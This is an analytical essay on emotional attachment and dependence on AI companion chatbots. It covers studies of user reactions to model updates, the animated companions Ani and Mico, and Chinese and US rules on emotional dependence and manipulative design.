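Emotional dependence should be easiest to see when people lose a chatbot, and companies have sometimes taken one away from many users at once. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor.

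| Posts on the chatbot's forum | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentioned mental health, among posts expressing attachment-related loss | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common after the updates, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Negative posts alone would show only that people disliked the updates, as users of any software might. The researchers classified the language of the posts but did not assess anyone clinically, so a post that mentions depression does not show that its writer was clinically depressed.

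This is stronger evidence than a one-time survey. The companies changed the chatbots for reasons that had little to do with any one user's mood, so an increase in loneliness among users is unlikely to explain a sudden change in the posts. The main weakness is that different people may have been posting before and after, since upset users have more reason to post after an update than contented users have in an ordinary month. De Freitas also notes that Reddit posters are more likely to be heavy users, and that some of the reaction may come from individual differences, such as having fewer friends offline.

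The study provides little support for the idea that attachment requires animation. Users mourned changes in what the chatbots would say and how warmly they said it, and some felt this loss with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Replika users reacted more strongly, but we can't attribute this to the companion's appearance, because Replika was also built for intimate relationships and its update came without the advance notice that OpenAI gave.

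Smaller studies of posts describe the grief in more detail. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* covers Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it. Some users grieved as they might for a dead friend. Because they were campaigning, they had a reason to describe their loss as strongly as they could, and OpenAI did restore the model for a time. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that users' understanding of a companion's ending depended on how final they thought it was, how they attributed agency, and how far they anthropomorphised the companion.

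Researchers could study animation in the same way, by comparing users' reactions before and after a company redesigns or removes an animated display but leaves the chatbot's replies and memory unchanged. Complaints that the app had become dull would suggest that the display was decoration, while posts saying that a companion no longer seemed to care, or was no longer itself, would suggest that the display had become part of users' bond with it.

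### Whether this is attachment or addiction

Dolan (2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, which examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had actually measured. In the psychologists' view, none of this evidence was enough to establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The reviewers took their standard for attachment from research on human relationships. A person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and is distressed by separation. By that standard, liking a chatbot or sensing a social presence is not enough to count as attachment. For problematic use, the reviewers looked for loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite conflict and harm.

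The review shows that its 12 studies did not establish attachment or addiction, but it does not rule out that some users have either. In one study's survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures suggest that people may turn to Replika for comfort, but they don't show how anyone would react to losing it. The review is also not exhaustive, and its team had to recheck the included studies after losing the detailed records of their original search.

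Those who see real dependence can reasonably point to what happens when people try to stop. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts by teenagers, many of whom said their chatbot use began as helpful or harmless but later became hard to stop. Matt Namvarpour, the study's first author, found conflict, withdrawal and relapse in the posts, and argues that this is "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes similar problems in the 334 posts studied in *The AI Genie Phenomenon*. Some people could not stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one reported chest pain when not talking to it.

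The reactions to the Replika and ChatGPT updates strengthen this reply because they show people distressed by a separation they had not chosen. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, compares the grief and anger after Replika's change to withdrawal, but acknowledges that these reactions may not amount to a diagnosable condition. People also grieve for friends, pets and cancelled television programmes without being addicted to them, so grief is better evidence of a bond than of an addiction.

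The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues and the new review both call for evidence of lasting impairment before anyone uses the word "addiction". Forum posts can't provide that evidence, because nobody has examined the people who wrote them. But emotional dependence is a weaker claim than addiction, and the posts make it hard to deny that some people are emotionally dependent, although they don't show how many.

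Better surveys alone won't establish how many users are emotionally dependent on chatbots, because most existing studies have other weaknesses too. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded 22 empirical studies of conversational AI by how much their evidence could support, placing 16 in a lower category and six in a moderate one. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might have graded some differently.

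*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, suggests the more precise question of whether a person can adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. It proposes that an inability to adapt may help predict lasting distress even after researchers account for general dependence on AI, but nobody has yet established this. The editorial also describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, developed with 1,259 people, that measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. This moral consideration is close to the obligation that Replika users described.

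## Animated chatbots on the market and the rules for them

Companies have added animated characters to chatbots without waiting for a trial of the animation's effects. xAI's Ani is a companion with a full animated body, while Microsoft's Mico is a cartoon face for a general-purpose assistant. Replika also has an avatar, but Character.AI became popular with little more than text and still pictures.

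### Ani and its other attractions

xAI added Ani to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. Ani is a three-dimensional anime girl in goth clothes that reacts to the conversation with movements and facial expressions. Social Media Today reported at the launch that users had to switch the companions on in the settings, and quoted Grok's own description of them as a "Fun way to engage with AI!" Reports of the price differed. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) said that Ani was for paying subscribers, but Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found it free in the iPhone app.

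Ani combines animation with other features. Tom's Guide describes a voice that conveys emotion, a flirtatious character and background jazz. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, describes an "Affection Level" that builds up over time, and Social Media Today reports that users have to reach a certain level before sexual content becomes available. Someone might therefore return to Ani out of fondness, for the sexual content, or to reach the next level, as in a video game.

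Movement can also be a reward in itself. An and colleagues' balloon cried to accompany an apology, whereas users can ask Ani to turn around, dance or show off an outfit. Ani doesn't always comply, and KOCPC's reviewer talked to it for a long time without getting a dance. This was probably a fault rather than a deliberate design, but people often persist for rewards that arrive only some of the time. CASA does not cover this kind of attraction, because a gambler can get hooked on a slot machine without treating it as a person.

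One reviewer in Apple's App Store preferred Ani to other AI girlfriends, and the first reason he gave was its 3D model, which moves and talks. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that "not safe for work" uses account for well over half of Grok's traffic. That figure covers all of Grok, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic Ani or its animation attracts.

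xAI could isolate the effect of the animation by freezing the avatar for randomly chosen users and changing nothing else. Comparing users at high and low affection levels would not work, because the level largely reflects how much someone has already talked to Ani.

### Mico and its removal

Microsoft introduced Mico in October 2025 for the voice mode of Copilot, its general assistant. Newsday (2025) describes it as a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or a flame. It changed shape and colour in response to the conversation, which Microsoft (2025) said would make talking to Copilot feel more natural. Users could turn it off. TechBriefly's *Microsoft brings back Clippy energy with a modern AI named Mico* (2025) says it appeared by default, but Windows Central (2025) says it did not. The default matters to researchers because people who choose to turn on an animated face may differ from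 people who don't.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in the launch announcement that the company was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". A friendly face could still lengthen conversations even if its designers didn't intend it to.

In August 2026, Microsoft began removing Mico from Copilot's voice mode. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* explains that the character will continue in Learn Live, a voice tutor, where it will have more to react to. Research gives this move some support, since cheerful on-screen tutors seem to motivate learners. *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) lists Mico with Bob, Clippy and Cortana among the many Microsoft characters that didn't last. But Microsoft's explanation gives no usage figures, so the removal doesn't show that people disliked Mico or were unaffected by it.

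Without Mico, Copilot's voice mode is a general assistant with little visible emotion. Microsoft says it designed Copilot to be "empathetic and supportive", so its words and voice can still convey feeling. SpaceXAI, which makes Ani, has also built a work agent. Its *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes how the designers considered the way the agent should show progress and when its work should become visible, which are matters of status signals rather than emotional displays.

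Mico's removal could provide some of the missing evidence about animation. Microsoft is updating accounts in batches, so some people still have Mico and others don't, but both groups can talk to Copilot. If the order of the batches is unrelated to how people use Copilot, Microsoft could compare the two groups' use of voice mode and ask how they feel about the chatbot.

The update also removes group chats and changes other parts of the app. To account for this, Microsoft could make the same comparison among people who had Mico switched off. They get the new app too but don't lose a character, so any extra change among Mico's users would suggest an effect of losing Mico. Microsoft apparently expects some users to be fond of Mico, because it advises users to take a screenshot if they like the look they chose for it.

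### Bonds formed through text

Replika began in 2017 as an app for exchanging messages with a chatbot, and its maker, Luka, later added a three-dimensional avatar. Users choose the avatar's appearance and clothes, and it moves even when nobody is typing. Luka markets Replika as "the AI companion who cares". The company kept the avatar when it removed erotic roleplay, but users still mourned their companions. The familiar animated avatar was evidently not enough to preserve the bond once the chatbot's words had changed.

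Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. In the company's early years, a character consisted mainly of a name, a still picture and the text it produced. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had exchanged messages for months with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. A lawsuit doesn't establish what caused his death, but the case suggests that people can form strong bonds with a chatbot that has no animated face. Chandra and colleagues also found attachment, though milder, among users of text-only chatbots.

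Animation is therefore not necessary for attachment, and probably not for dependence. But this doesn't show whether animation adds to either. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of lung cancer even though people who have never smoked can get it.

Comparing dependence rates between services wouldn't show whether animation causes dependence either, because the services attract different people. In an invented example, 10 per cent of a text service's users and 40 per cent of an animated service's users arrive looking for a partner. On both services, one in ten of these people becomes dependent, and nobody else does. The text service would then have a dependence rate of 1 per cent and the animated one 4 per cent, even though the animation had no effect.

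The comparison could also hide an effect of animation. If the text service had a better memory or more engagingly written characters, it might have the higher rate even though animation increased dependence on the animated service.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional dependence itself. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Measures list text, images, audio and video as forms of this interaction, but none of their 32 articles mentions animation or facial expressions.

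China's rules exempt customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft published in late 2025 left it unclear whether the rules would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, reads the final version as covering chatbots that aim to build and maintain an emotional relationship. On this reading, having a voice or a personality isn't enough to bring a chatbot under the rules. A customer-service balloon that cried over a lost letter would probably be exempt, while a companion like Ani would not.

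Article 8 forbids providers from pandering excessively to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction. It also mentions damage to users' real relationships, but translators disagree about how this relates to the ban on inducing dependence. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, a provider seems to break the rule only if the dependence also damages those relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats such damage as a separate violation. Article 10 more clearly forbids providers from making dependence, control of users' psychology or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

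These articles concern a provider's aims and the effects of its product. A regulator who objected to a weeping avatar would therefore need some reason to think it causes dependence or that the company meant it to. No trial has yet shown that animation causes dependence, so the company's design documents might be more useful evidence.

Other articles require providers to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and to prominently warn anyone who seems excessively dependent. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. *Drawing Safety Boundaries for "AI Companionship"* (Zhong, 2026) found that apps such as EVE and MoMood had made users verify their identity, and that some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

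The two-hour reminder suits addiction better than emotional dependence. Someone who opens the app for ten minutes every night because she can't sleep without it would never see the reminder. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, session length also did not indicate self-described dependence.

Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids the provider from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction. This seems to cover many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether the article covers a balloon that droops for a second as the app closes, because the user can still leave at once. If the drooping balloon made the user feel guilty enough to come back sooner, Articles 8 and 10 would be more relevant.

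Adding such a display might also require a safety assessment, since providers must do one when they add features to a companion service. But Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. Fines for breaking the rules reach 100,000 yuan in serious cases and 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. The power to order a company to stop the service is probably a stronger deterrent.

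China's largest companies responded by removing characters. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, closed their user-built personas around 15 July with about ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry at losing a companion they saw as a lover. A rule meant to prevent dependence thus led to separations that can reveal it. The companies removed each character as a whole, so the reactions don't show how much its appearance mattered.

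A separate Chinese draft comes closer to regulating visual expression. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) reports that it covers "digital humans", virtual figures that simulate human appearance. Huang Chunlin, a lawyer, counts cartoon figures among them. Ani would probably qualify, but a speech balloon would not, even if it cried. Mico, a blob with a face, is a harder case. The law firm Han Kun (2026) sees the draft as filling a gap between the rules for emotional conversation and those for physical robots. The public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the draft as still under consideration.

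### American state laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, for example by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features". This wording helps determine which products the law covers, but the law does not restrict the features themselves. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law's only restriction on visual material concerns sexually explicit content for minors, so it could affect Ani's sexual displays but not its smiles. New York's law similarly requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

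CASA suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI will do little to prevent attachment, because most of them already know. Disclosure could still help a user who has begun to believe that a chatbot suffers, but a notice that reads only "you are talking to an AI" leaves out the fact that software adds the animated tears to every apology.

Two laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 deal more directly with manipulation. According to Just Security, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 restrict tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. Ani's affection levels resemble a reward loop, and a companion that weeps at goodbye resembles simulated abandonment. If the rule covers only messages, companies and regulators may have to argue about whether a drooping posture without words counts as a message.

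No American law contains a general ban like China's on making adults emotionally dependent on chatbots. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University who compared China's draft with the New York and California laws, attributes the difference to how each country views users. American law lets adults decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable within the relationship.

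Yao Rong, an education professor whom Zhong interviewed, argues that a platform hasn't necessarily met its obligations just by adding pop-up reminders and a mode for minors. She thinks regulators should also consider whether the product's design encourages people to keep talking and strengthens their dependence. Regulators could examine an animated display in this way even if no law mentions animation, but they would need to know what happens when a company switches the display off.
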